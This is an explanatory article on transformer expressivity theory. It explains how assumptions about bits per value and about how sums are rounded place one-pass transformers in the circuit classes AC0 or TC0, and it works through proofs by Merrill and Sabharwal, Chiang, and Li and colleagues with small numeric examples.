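# Numerical precision assumptions in transformer expressivity results, and which of them fit bf16 and fp8 inference

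## Transformers, floating-point numbers and the circuit classes AC0 and TC0

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The expressive power of transformers is the set of problems that the architecture could solve with some choice of weights, whether or not training would find those weights. Theorists usually state results about expressive power using circuit classes, which are sets of problems that Boolean circuits of a given size and depth can solve.

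Some theorems place a transformer that runs once over its input in AC0, a class whose circuits cannot count, while others place it in TC0, whose circuits can, and some idealised transformers fall outside both classes. Most of the difference comes from how many bits each theorem assumes the network has for each number it computes. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives AC0 as the upper bound when the number of bits is constant and TC0 when it grows with the logarithm of the input length. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) has a sharper result for transformers whose input includes blank tokens as extra working space. Once such a network has enough room for its intermediate values, all that matters about the number of bits is whether it grows with input length, not how fast. Infinitely many bits could in theory take a transformer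 well beyond these bounds, according to the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), which also calls the assumption unrealistic for current architectures.

### One forward pass

A forward pass is a single run of the network from input to output. The input is a string of n tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector of d numbers by adding a vector for the token's identity to a vector for its position. The n vectors then go through a fixed number of layers, each with an attention part and a feedforward part.

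In the attention part, fixed matrices turn the vector of each token i into a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The score s_ij, which measures how relevant token j is to token i, is the dot product of q_i and k_j divided by the square root of the key's length. Softmax attention, the standard mechanism, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 and then averages the values with those weights:

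```
weight_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + exp(s_i2) + ... + exp(s_in))
output_i  = weight_i1 * v_1 + weight_i2 * v_2 + ... + weight_in * v_n
```

Both lines contain a sum over all n tokens, the first in its denominator. These are the only sums in the forward pass whose number of terms grows with the length of the text. Dot products and matrix multiplications also add numbers, but their number of terms depends on the size of the vectors. Models that generate text use a mask so that token i attends only to itself and earlier tokens, but at the last token the sums still run over the whole input.

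The feedforward part processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, replaces negative entries in the result with zero and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, the network computes its output from the final token's vector. A language model uses that vector to pick the next token. For a yes-or-no problem, the form that most theorems use, the network reduces the vector to a number between 0 and 1 and accepts the input if that number is at least one half.

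A simple case shows why the two long sums matter. Suppose the input is a string of n bits, all scores are equal, and each token's value is its bit. Every weight is then 1/n, and the output is the fraction of 1s in the input, which a feedforward layer can compare with one half. *Transformers with softmax attention* (2024), a chapter of lecture notes on the theory of neural networks, bases its general counting construction on this kind of uniform attention. The construction needs arithmetic that can represent 1/n and add n such terms without losing them to rounding.

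Softmax is hard to analyse because of its exponentials, so theorists often replace it with an idealisation. Average-hard attention divides all the weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens. Unique-hard attention gives all of it to the leftmost of these, so it has no long sum to compute. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that unique-hard transformers stay inside AC0 even with arbitrary rational numbers. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) explains that these networks can only produce a limited number of different vectors, on the order of n after the embedding, n² after the next layer, and so on for a fixed number of layers. A label of about log n bits is enough to tell the vectors apart, so the extra precision adds nothing. This is fairly good evidence that precision matters because of the averaging, not because of the size of the numbers.

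### Floating-point numbers and rounding

Computers store a network's numbers in floating point, as m × 2^e, where the integer m (the significand) holds the significant digits and the exponent e sets the scale. The lecture-notes chapter uses a p-bit format that gives half the bits to m and half to e. With p = 8, m and e have 4 bits each and range from −8 to 7.

In this toy format 16 is 4 × 2^2 and the next larger number is 5 × 2^2 = 20, so 16 + 1 rounds back to 16. The smallest positive number is 1 × 2^−8 = 1/256. If the uniform attention described above covers 1,000 tokens, each weight should be 1/1,000. That is closer to 0 than to 1/256, so every weight rounds to zero and the count is lost. A larger constant p only raises the length at which this happens, so for any fixed number of bits, a long enough input rounds all the uniform weights to zero. *Transformers with softmax attention* attributes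 this argument to William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, two theorists who work on growing precision.

Rounding also means that the order of addition can change the result. The same chapter gives an example with 50-bit significands and the numbers 1, −1 and 2^−100.

```
(1 + (−1)) + 2^−100  =  0 + 2^−100  =  2^−100
1 + (−1 + 2^−100)    =  1 + (−1)    =  0
```

Storing −1 + 2^−100 exactly would take about 100 significant bits, so in the second line the computer rounds it to −1 and loses the small term. Rounded addition, unlike exact addition, is therefore not associative, meaning that the placement of the brackets can change the result.

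Rounding after every addition can make counting fail. Suppose a computer adds up 100 ones in the 8-bit toy format this way. When the total reaches 8, which is 4 × 2^1, the next representable number is 10, and 9 lies exactly halfway. The usual rule for ties picks the even significand, so 8 + 1 rounds back to 8 and the total never grows further. If the computer instead finds the exact sum and rounds once at the end, it gets 96, the nearest representable number to 100. A theorem about transformers with limited precision therefore has to specify how sums are rounded, for example after every addition or once at the end, as well as the number of bits.

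### Circuits, uniformity and three classes

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates that takes n input bits and outputs one bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem about strings of any length needs a circuit family, with one circuit for each n. The classes AC0 and TC0 limit how size and depth may grow with n.

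- AC0 allows constant depth, a number of gates polynomial in n, and AND, OR and NOT gates, where an AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs.
- TC0 is AC0 with majority gates added. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.
- NC1 allows depth proportional to log n, again with polynomially many gates, but each gate takes at most two inputs.

Without a further condition, the circuits for different lengths can be unrelated, and a family could even have the answers to a problem that no program can solve hard-wired into it, length by length. Theorists exclude this by requiring uniformity, which means that one simple algorithm generates every circuit in the family. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives a common version, logspace uniformity. A single Turing machine receives n, written as n ones, and an index i, and outputs the i-th bit of the description of the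 n-th circuit using working memory proportional to log n. Some theorems use a stricter condition that requires a faster generating algorithm.

Transformers are a natural match for constant-depth circuits because the number of layers does not change with the length of the text, and each layer processes all tokens in parallel. A proof can replace each operation with a small circuit and stack these circuits, and the total depth stays constant as long as each circuit has constant depth. Whether AND, OR and NOT gates suffice depends on the operation. According to *Transformers with softmax attention*, AC0 circuits can add two numbers, compare two numbers and find the largest of n numbers. Adding n numbers and dividing are both in TC0. Softmax attention sums n terms, divides, and then sums n terms again.

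### What counting adds

The two standard test problems are majority, which is deciding whether a string of bits contains more 1s than 0s, and parity, which is deciding whether the number of 1s is odd. Neither is in AC0, which was proved in the 1980s without relying on any conjecture.

A depth-two circuit that feeds AND gates into one OR gate needs exponentially many gates to compute parity. If an AND gate does not read some input bit, then any string that makes it output 1 still does so after that bit is flipped. The flip changes the parity, so the circuit is wrong on one of the two strings. Each AND gate must therefore read all n bits, which means it can output 1 on only one string. Half of all strings have odd parity, so the circuit needs 2^(n−1) AND gates. Deeper circuits need fewer gates, but the proof shows that no constant depth reduces the number to a polynomial in n.

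Circuits with majority gates can compute parity in a few layers, with a number of gates roughly proportional to the string length n. Extra inputs fixed at 0 or 1 shift a majority gate's threshold from half the inputs to any chosen number k, so a circuit can test for every k in parallel whether the string has at least k ones. The number of ones is exactly k when the test for k succeeds and the test for k + 1 fails. An OR over all odd k then gives the parity. For the string 1011, the tests for 1, 2 and 3 succeed and the test for 4 fails, so the count is 3 and the parity is odd.

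### Proved and conjectured separations

AC0 is contained in TC0, TC0 in NC1, NC1 in L (the problems solvable with logarithmic memory), and L in P (the problems solvable in polynomial time). Majority is in TC0 but not in AC0, so AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0. Nobody has proved that any of the later containments is strict.

Most theorists expect TC0 to be smaller than NC1. The usual candidates for problems in NC1 but outside TC0 are ones that seem to need sequential steps, such as composing a long list of permutations of five objects. Lin and Barcelo point out that NC1 contains every regular language, meaning every problem a finite-state machine can solve in one pass over the input, and that it is unknown whether TC0 contains them all. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the separation between TC0 and NC1 as widely believed but unproven, and its own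 hardness result assumes it.

According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), proving that some explicit problem needs more than polynomially many gates in general TC0 circuits is a central open problem, and strong lower bounds are missing even for threshold circuits of depth three. In August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question, which a proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would have settled. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. This was a big advance in complexity theory, but in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow judged that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

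A transformer in AC0 cannot compute parity or majority on inputs of every length, and this is proven without further assumptions. For a transformer in TC0, the claim that it cannot compose rearrangements of five objects depends on the assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) points out that transformers with logarithmically many bits cannot solve any problem proven to be outside logspace-uniform TC0. Such proofs exist for problems that provably need more than logarithmic memory, but not for everyday problems in P.

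### The four precision regimes

Precision p is the number of bits that represent each value inside the network. Theorists treat it as a function of the input length n. Lin and Barcelo distinguish four regimes, shown here with sample values and the bound for a single forward pass with softmax attention.

| Regime | Bits per value | Example at n = 1,000 | Same example at n = 1,000,000 | Upper bound |
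|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant precision | p = c | 16 | 16 | AC0 |
| Log precision | p at most c · log n | 10 | 20 | TC0 |
| Polynomial precision | p at most n^c | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | TC0 |
| Unbounded precision | exact rational or real numbers | no limit | no limit | neither bound applies |

Here c is any constant independent of n, and the logarithms in the examples are base 2. Constant precision is also called fixed precision or finite precision.

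Real hardware has a fixed number of bits, so regimes in which precision grows with input length need a justification. Lin and Barcelo argue that, in practice, an engineer who needs more precision or memory can upgrade the hardware. Log precision also has a mathematical advantage. It takes about log n bits to write down a position in the text or a count of tokens, so the network can represent 1/n at every length, which avoids the problem with vanishing weights. Kolaitis and Sengupta treat log precision as the common choice and add that constant precision is less informative for theorists because it puts too many transformer variants in the same class.

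The bound in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* depends on the product of precision and width, where width is the number of values in each token's vector. The simple split between constant and growing precision holds only when this product is at least of order log n. Log precision meets this condition at any width. With constant precision, the vectors must get longer as the text does, and even then the network stays in AC0, so the extra storage does not let it count without limit.

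### Theorems about every length at once

Membership in a circuit class is a property of an infinite family of inputs. Kolaitis and Sengupta stress that the input length n is not a parameter of a transformer in this theory. The formal model takes strings of any length, as a finite automaton does, whereas a real model has a large but fixed context window (their example is 256,000 tokens).

AC0 and TC0 cannot be told apart at any single input length. For n = 20, the depth-two circuit for parity has 524,288 AND gates, but the definition of AC0 restricts only how that number grows with n. The constant-precision and log-precision regimes also overlap at bounded lengths. A network with 16 bits per value has constant precision by definition, but it also has at least log2 n bits per value for inputs of up to 65,536 tokens, so over that range it meets the bit count of the log-precision theorems too.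 Whether it can count that far depends on how its format divides the 16 bits between significand and exponent and on how the hardware rounds sums. The asymptotic theorems leave out such constants.

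## Proofs that let precision grow with input length

In the theorems where precision grows with input length, the network and its weights stay fixed, and only the number of bits per value increases for longer inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, gave the first bound of this type with uniform circuits. They assume that every value has O(log n) bits, meaning at most a constant times log n, where n is the input length. Under this assumption, they prove that logspace-uniform TC0 circuits can compute everything the transformer computes. Their proof allows any attention function, including softmax.

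### The log-precision theorem

The proof turns the transformer into a circuit one operation at a time. Most operations in a forward pass are local, meaning they take only one or two token vectors as input. These include embedding a token, scoring a pair of tokens (including the exponential), multiplying a weight by a value, and the whole feedforward part. The only operations that aren't local are the two sums over all n tokens.

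A lookup table is enough for local operations. The network's width is fixed and each entry has O(log n) bits, so the input to a local operation has at most c · log n bits for some constant c, and can take at most 2^(c · log n) = n^c values. The circuit has one AND gate per value, which checks whether the input equals that value. For each output bit, an OR gate combines the AND gates for the values that should set that bit to 1. With a layer of NOT gates on the inputs, the circuit has depth 3 and size polynomial in n. If n is 1,024 and the input has 20 bits, the table has 1,048,576 rows, which is n². The table works for any function, so the proof doesn't depend on how the network multiplies or exponentiates.

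The n terms of a long sum have about n · log n bits in total, so a table for such sums would be exponentially large. Merrill and Sabharwal instead define the sum of n floating-point numbers in three steps.

1. Multiply all the numbers by the same power of 2, chosen so that even the smallest representable number becomes an integer.
2. Add the integers exactly.
3. Keep the leading bits of the total as the significand, drop the rest and undo the scaling in the exponent.

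In the 8-bit toy format, exponents go down to −8, so the scaling factor is 2^8 = 256. A hundred ones become a hundred copies of 256, which add up to 25,600. Truncating this total back to the format gives 96. With log precision, the exponent has O(log n) bits, so its range is polynomial in n and the scaled integers have polynomially many bits. TC0 circuits can add n integers of that length. This addition is the only step in the proof that needs threshold gates, and the other steps use only AND, OR and NOT gates.

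These three steps make up exact-then-round summation. Merrill and Sabharwal chose this definition because real computers also discard small terms when they add floating-point numbers. But a processor that rounds after every addition computes a different function, which this proof does not cover. The other TC0 proofs for limited precision discussed below make the same assumption about sums.

What remains is to stack the circuits. If D is the depth of the circuit for a long sum, one layer of the transformer costs:

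```
score for every pair of tokens       3
sum in the softmax denominator       D
weight times value                   3
sum of the weighted values           D
feedforward part                     3
one layer                            9 + 2D
```

A transformer with L layers therefore becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2D) · L, where the 3 is for the embeddings. Neither L nor D depends on n, so the depth is constant.

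Uniformity requires that a Turing machine with O(log n) memory can print this circuit. To print a table, the machine loops over all inputs of c · log n bits, using a counter of that length, and computes the function's value for each. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore also require the local functions to run in O(log n) memory. The machine pads the tables with unused gates to the same size, so it can calculate the number of any output gate without storing what it has already printed.

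The theorem implies that if logspace-uniform TC0 differs from P, no log-precision transformer can solve systems of linear equations exactly at every input length, or decide whether an arbitrary context-free grammar generates a given string. It also implies that any problem such a transformer can solve is no harder than deciding whether a path connects two points in an undirected graph.

### Why log n bits

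In their first paper, Merrill and Sabharwal give two reasons for assuming O(log n) bits of precision. A vector can then hold its token's position and pointers to a constant number of other positions. But it cannot hold the entire input, so the network has to spread its work over many token vectors. They considered this a fair picture of GPT-3, a 2020 language model that read up to 2,048 tokens and used 16- or 32-bit values.

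Uniform attention is another reason to let precision grow with input length. In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that the equal weights of 1/n all round to zero when the precision p is below log log n. At n = 65,536, log log n is only 4, while log n is 16. Uniform attention therefore does not by itself require precision to grow as fast as log n, but storing positions and exact counts does.

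Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that real transformers use fixed precision, which they describe as more restrictive than log precision. The TC0 upper bound still covers fixed-precision networks that sum exactly and round once, because a fixed number of bits is at most a constant times log n, but the bound may be loose for them.

They also caution that the result is asymptotic, so a real transformer might still solve hard problems on inputs that are short relative to its precision. The theorem covers only a single forward pass, not a model that reads its own output back in as new input.

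### Majority quantifiers

The 2023 paper gives the same bound in a sharper form, as a logic. A sentence in first-order logic with majority, or FO(M), makes claims about positions in the input string. It can say which token stands at position i, compare positions, and read individual bits of a position's binary form. Besides "for some i" and "for all i" it has a majority quantifier M, where "M i" means "for at least half of all positions i". This sentence describes the strings that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's:

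```
(M i: a(i))  and  (M j: b(j))  and  not (for some k, l: a(k) and b(l) and l < k)
```

The first two parts require the a's and b's to each fill exactly half the string, and the third rules out a b before an a. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that every log-precision transformer classifier is equivalent to a single FO(M) sentence that covers inputs of all lengths.

The proof again uses circuits. FO(M) defines exactly the languages in log-time-uniform TC0, a result from 1990. Log-time uniformity means that an algorithm can determine the type of gate i, and whether a wire runs from gate i to gate j, in time proportional to log n. To meet this condition, Merrill and Sabharwal pad the circuit for each component of the transformer to the same size, a power of 2, so that the algorithm can find which component a gate belongs to by shifting the bits of the gate's number.

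The stricter uniformity gives at least one limit that does not depend on any conjecture, namely that log-precision transformers cannot compute permanents of Boolean matrices. Another corollary is that a log-precision transformer's answer on any input is one bit of the quotient of two integers, where first-order formulas define both integers and the bit's position from the input.

This is only an upper bound. Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many FO(M) sentences have no equivalent transformer, and they conjecture that sentences with at most two levels of nested quantifiers are enough to describe all transformers. In the other direction, they proved in the 2022 paper that a transformer with 2d layers can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth d if the input includes a description of the circuit. This is weaker than showing that transformers can compute everything in TC0 without being given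 the circuit.

### Average-hard attention with exact fractions

Average-hard attention needed its own proof because Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem does not automatically cover it. Strobl (2023) showed in *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* that average-hard transformers with O(log n)-bit floating-point numbers are in logspace-uniform TC0. In this model, an attention head averages the selected vectors exactly, as rational numbers, and then truncates the result once.

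*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) removes the truncation. Average-hard attention has no exponential, so if the weights and embeddings are rational, every value in the network is also rational, and a computer can store it exactly as a pair of integers. The theorem excludes layer normalisation, a rescaling step in standard transformers, because it takes a square root, and the square root of a rational number can be irrational.

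The integers can get long because adding fractions requires a common denominator, which in the worst case is the product of all the denominators. For example, 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 = 71/105, so denominators of 2 or 3 bits produce one of 7 bits. A sum of n fractions with k bits each can need about n · k bits. A layer has a fixed number of other operations, so they lengthen the integers only by a constant factor. Each layer can therefore multiply the number of bits by about n, and position embeddings with p bits can produce values with on the order of p · n^L bits after L layers. With n = 1,000, p = 10 and two layers, that is ten million bits per value.

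This is still polynomial in n, since L is fixed. But a lookup table for numbers of that length would have exponentially many rows, so Chiang has to use circuits that do the arithmetic. The hard part is multiplying n long integers together to get a common denominator. Hesse, Allender and Barrington proved in 2002 that uniform TC0 can do this, and division follows from it. Average-hard transformers with exact fractions are therefore in log-time-uniform TC0.

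### A 2022 theorem with no bound at all

This appears to contradict an earlier theorem in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith, 2022), which studied the same kind of attention under the name saturated attention. The paper showed that these transformers stay in non-uniform TC0 with floating-point numbers, but can recognise every formal language with rational numbers, even languages that no computer program can decide.

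Their construction has a single layer. The embedding gives position i the value 1/p_i if its bit is 1, where p_i is the i-th prime number, and 0 otherwise. An attention head adds these values over the whole string. For the input 1011 the sum, leaving aside the division by n, is

```
1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 = 59/70,   and   70 = 2 · 5 · 7
```

The primes that divide the denominator are the first, third and fourth, so this single number encodes the positions of the 1s. The feedforward part, which the paper calls the activation function, then recovers the input from the denominator and outputs the right answer.

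The last step is suspicious because Merrill and colleagues allow the activation function to be any function whose output is at most a constant factor longer than its input. A yes-or-no answer is only one bit long, so any function that returns one qualifies, even if it is uncomputable. They acknowledge that the construction is unrealistic, both for this reason and because of the prime-number embedding.

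Chiang's theorem shows that, of the two, the arbitrary activation function is the one that matters. The theorem allows rational numbers and position embeddings like 1/p_i, which need only O(log n) bits. But it requires the feedforward part to be an ordinary network that adds, multiplies and sets negative values to zero, and with that restriction the bound holds again.

| Theorem (average-hard attention) | Longest values | Feedforward part | Result |
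|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and colleagues, floating point | O(log n) bits | almost any function | non-uniform TC0 |
| Merrill and colleagues, rationals | at least about n · log n bits | almost any function | every language |
| Chiang, rationals | order p · n^L bits | ordinary feedforward network | uniform TC0 |

Floating-point numbers helped in the 2022 paper because their denominators are powers of 2, so the common denominator of n such numbers is the largest one. A sum of n numbers with O(log n) bits therefore also has O(log n) bits, and a lookup table can compute any activation function of that sum. Without this limit on bits, arbitrary activation functions would give the network unlimited power.

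Another theorem in the same paper supports this reading. If the embedding may place the value 2^(i−1) at position i, attention can pack the whole input into one long integer, using either floating-point numbers or rationals. If the activation functions may also run any polynomial-time algorithm, the transformers recognise exactly the problems in P. So with either number type, the bound fails when a single vector can store the whole input and the feedforward part can compute far more than a real feedforward network can.

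Counting bits does not help with exact real numbers, because a real weight can have infinitely many bits. *Average Attention Transformers and Arithmetic Circuits* (Ehrmuth and Strieker, 2026) instead compares average-hard transformers with arithmetic circuits, whose gates add, multiply or take the sign of real numbers in one step. It shows that constant-depth circuits of this type can compute everything these transformers compute, and that a transformer can simulate such a circuit when it receives the circuit as input. The transformers in the paper use small arithmetic circuits in place of feedforward networks. The result applies to exact arithmetic, but TC0 has no counterpart to a gate that handles a real number in one step, and the paper does not cover softmax.

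### Softmax with polynomially many bits

Softmax produces irrational numbers, which must be rounded to fit in a finite number of bits. Chiang lets each number have p bits in its significand and about p bits in its exponent, where p may grow as fast as any fixed power of the input length n. To approximate exp(x), a circuit writes it as the product of a power of 2 and the exponential of a small remainder. It then approximates the second factor by summing a number of Taylor series terms proportional to p, which keeps the relative error to at most 2^(−p).

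The long sum is harder because the scaling trick from the log-precision proof no longer works. The trick turns every number into an integer whose length is about the range of the exponent, which is about 2^p for a p-bit exponent. That length is polynomial in n when p is proportional to log n, but exponential when p is n, which would make the circuit too large.

Chiang sorts the terms into blocks by exponent. Two terms go in the same block if their exponents differ by less than 2p + log n (rounded up), or if a chain of terms with gaps that small connects them. The exponents within a block span at most n · (2p + log n), which is polynomial, so the circuit can add the block exactly with the old method. The gaps between blocks are wide enough that terms below the leading block can change the rounded result only by breaking a tie.

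A small example shows how this works. With p = 4 and n = 4, the cutoff is 8 + 2 = 10. Suppose the four terms are

```
9 · 2^15,    8 · 2^11,    −8 · 2^−7,    −8 · 2^−16
```

The exponents 15 and 11 form one block and −7 and −16 form another, since 11 and −7 are 18 apart. The leading block adds up to 9.5 · 2^15, exactly halfway between two representable numbers. The second block is negative, so the true sum is slightly below the halfway point and rounds to 9 · 2^15. Rounding the leading block alone would give 10 · 2^15, because ties go to the even significand. The circuit needs only the sign of the second block, and it never has to write out the zeros between the blocks.

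With this step, every operation of a softmax transformer with polynomially many bits is in log-time-uniform TC0. Raising the precision from log n bits to n bits, or to n^10, therefore does not change the upper bound. Chiang admits that such precision is far beyond anything practical, but the result answers the objection that the earlier theorems kept transformers inside TC0 only by limiting their bits.

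The theorem still depends on computing sums exactly and then rounding the result. Chiang notes that other theorists argue for rounding after each addition, which keeps a transformer in AC0 when precision is constant.

### Output error and margin

The details of rounding can change what a transformer computes, so Chiang also proposes a definition that leaves them out. It limits the error of the final output instead of fixing the number of bits at every step. For any softmax transformer and any fixed k, some function in uniform TC0 approximates the exact, real-valued output to within 2^(−n^k) on inputs of length n.

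The proof bounds how much errors can grow. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that a transformer's intermediate values stay below a fixed limit however long the input is. An operation therefore increases an existing error by at most a constant factor, or by a factor of n if it is a sum over n tokens. A forward pass has a fixed number of operations in sequence, so together they multiply an error by at most a fixed power of n. If the circuit starts with polynomially many bits, it has more than enough precision to absorb this growth.

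This leads to a result about softmax transformers that do not round. Suppose a transformer accepts an input when its output is positive and rejects it when the output is negative. It has margin ε if the output is always above ε or below −ε. An approximation with error at most ε then has the same sign as the exact output, so it gives the same answers. Every language that an exact softmax transformer recognises with margin 2^(−n^k), for some fixed k, is therefore in TC0. This requirement is weak even with k = 2, since at n = 100 the output only has to stay 2^(−10,000) away from zero. By the same argument, O(log n) bits are enough for a margin of 1/n^k, which Chiang suggests as a more realistic case to study.

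The theorem does not cover exact softmax transformers with smaller margins. If some network's output came as close to zero as 2^(−2^n) on certain inputs, a polynomial number of bits might not be enough to determine its sign, and the proof would not apply to the language that network recognises. Results for fixed number formats do not cover these transformers either. For instance, the softmax construction in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) relies on 32-bit underflow and does not carry over to exact real numbers. One way to settle the question would be to prove that the output of an exact softmax transformer can never be that close to zero without being zero, which would extend the TC0 bound to all of them.

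## Proofs that hold precision constant

The TC0 proofs with growing precision round each long sum only once, at the end. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead used the same number of bits per value at every input length n, and added terms from left to right, rounding after each addition. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers then stays in AC0, even if its width grows polynomially with n.

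Their argument for this model is that computers run transformers with 16- or 32-bit numbers and round as they go. They also reply to Merrill and Sabharwal's point that uniform attention needs growing precision. Llama 2 (2023) reads up to 4,096 tokens and uses the 16-bit format bf16, which cannot represent 257. If the softmax denominator is a bf16 number, the model cannot attend uniformly to 257 tokens, yet it works well.

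The paper's arithmetic follows IEEE 754, the usual standard for floating point, except that it has no infinity. A result that is too large saturates, meaning it becomes the largest representable number.

### A running total as a finite automaton

As in the log-precision proof, lookup tables can replace the local operations, and only the long sums are difficult. These include the two sums over all tokens and, if the width grows with n, the dot products.

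A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and reads its input one symbol at a time. Its next state depends only on the current state and the symbol. A rounded running sum is a finite automaton whose state is the current total q and whose input symbol is the next term x. The next state is q + x after rounding. The automaton has one state for each representable number, so a 16-bit format gives at most 65,536 states.

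Some finite automata compute functions that AC0 circuits cannot. For example, a two-state automaton computes parity by switching state at every 1. Rounded sums cannot do this because rounding preserves order. If q ≥ q', then q + x ≥ q' + x, and rounding both sums to the nearest representable number never reverses the inequality. Li and colleagues call an automaton with this property "ordered".

An ordered automaton is counter-free, meaning that no repeated block of terms can make its total cycle through two or more values. Suppose a block repeats, and the first block raises the total from q to r. The second starts from r, which is above q, so it must end at least as high as the first did. The total therefore never falls from one block to the next, and since it can take only finitely many values, it eventually stops changing. If the first block lowers the total, the same argument works downwards.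 The parity automaton is not counter-free, because each 1 swaps its two states.

The rest of the proof uses older theorems. Krohn and Rhodes showed in 1965 that any automaton splits into a cascade of simpler ones, each of which reads the input and the states of those before it. For a counter-free automaton, the components can all be reset automata, in which every symbol either leaves the state unchanged or sets it to a fixed value. For example, a running total that can only be 0 or 1 is a reset automaton. Adding 1 always gives 1 and subtracting 1 always gives 0, so the last non-zero term determines the total.

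AC0 circuits can simulate a reset automaton by finding the last symbol that set its state. For each position i and each state v, an AND gate checks that symbol i sets the state to v and that no later symbol sets it again. An OR gate then combines these checks over all positions.

The circuit for the whole cascade has on the order of n³ gates. Its depth depends on the number of automaton states, which is constant only because the number format is fixed. If the precision grows with n, the number of states grows too, and this proof no longer gives constant depth.

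### The same terms under different rules

Consider a counter that holds whole numbers from −3 to 3 and saturates at both ends. It adds five +1s and five −1s in two different orders:

```
+1s first:    1   2   3   3   3   2   1   0  −1  −2
−1s first:   −1  −2  −3  −3  −3  −2  −1   0   1   2
```

The results are −2 and 2. In each case, the two terms that arrive while the counter is at its bound have no effect. Exact addition with one final rounding gives 0 in any order.

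This difference is enough to change the circuit class. The counter has seven values, which fit in three bits. Halving them gives the multiples of 0.5 from −1.5 to 1.5, which are the values of the smallest fixed-point format that Li and colleagues allow. An attention head in this format can give every token a weight of 1. If all scores are 1.5, every exponential is about 4.5 and saturates at 1.5. The denominator also saturates at 1.5, so each weight is 1.5/1.5 = 1. Li and colleagues use the same technique in one of their constructions.

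Suppose the head's value is 0.5 for each 1 in the input and −0.5 for each 0. With exact-then-round summation, the output is positive exactly when the input has more 1s than 0s, so this three-bit transformer computes majority, which is not in AC0. With step-by-step rounding, the same three-bit head is the saturating counter from the example, and the AC0 bound applies.

How overflow is handled also matters. In ordinary 3-bit integer arithmetic, 3 + 1 wraps round to −4. Adding 1 repeatedly then cycles through all eight values, so addition no longer preserves order. A head that adds 1 for each 1 in the input could compute parity from the last bit of the total.

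Recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a memory of fixed size, are similarly sensitive to the choice of arithmetic. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) studies one family of them, diagonal state-space models. These models cannot count modulo an even number in floating-point arithmetic, but they can count modulo any even number with unsigned integers.

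### Fixed-point numbers with log n bits

Li and colleagues proved a TC0 bound for log precision with step-by-step rounding, using fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent and are evenly spaced. Adding two such numbers is exact unless the total overflows, so only saturation can cause error in a sum.

The proof uses this to recover the saturated total from exact sums. A TC0 circuit can compute all the exact partial sums in parallel and compare them to find a step at which the saturating counter is at a bound and after which it loses no more terms. From there, ordinary addition is correct. When the +1s come first in the example, this is the fifth step, where the counter is at 3 and the remaining terms add up to −5, which gives −2. To ensure that such a step always exists, the circuit also puts a few extra terms at the start that push the counter to a bound and then back to the first real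 term.

Floating-point numbers are harder to analyze because any addition can introduce rounding error, and the size of that error depends on the current total. In 2024, Li and colleagues left open whether the TC0 bound also holds for log precision when the format has exponent bits, even a constant number of them. The TC0 theorems that assume sums are computed exactly and then rounded don't settle this question.

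Li and colleagues also left tree-shaped sums to later work. In a tree-shaped sum, the computer adds the terms in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on. After the first round, each addition combines two partial totals, whereas the automaton in the AC0 proof adds one new term to a running total.

### Width as a substitute for precision

A vector with d entries of p bits each can take at most 2^(p·d) values. If d and p are both constant, a long enough text has more positions than there are possible vectors, so some positions must share one. Increasing the width d to about log₂ n avoids this, because entries of +1 or −1 are then enough to give each of n positions its own vector. A million positions need 20 entries.

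Attention can use these digits to look up a single position. In Li and colleagues' construction, the query contains the digits of the target position, with a 1 after each digit. Each token's key contains the digits of its own position, with a −1 after each digit, and every entry in the key is multiplied by B, the largest representable number. Each pair of digits adds B to the score if they match and subtracts B if they don't. The entry after each digit then subtracts another B.

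In the seven-value format, B is 1.5. A query for position 5, which is 101 in binary, gives these terms:

```
key of position 5 (101):  +1.5 −1.5   +1.5 −1.5   +1.5 −1.5    total  0
key of position 7 (111):  +1.5 −1.5   −1.5 −1.5   +1.5 −1.5    total −1.5
```

After the first disagreement the total is −1.5, and it returns to −1.5 after every later pair of terms. The exponential of 0 is 1, while the exponential of −1.5 is about 0.22, which rounds to 0 in this format. The token at position 5 therefore gets all the weight, however long the text is.

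Li and colleagues prove that transformers of polynomial width can solve exactly the problems in AC0 with constant precision, and exactly those in TC0 with log-precision fixed-point arithmetic. Both results allow a different network for each input length n, so they concern the non-uniform versions of the classes. Transformers with a width of only about log n are strictly weaker in both cases.

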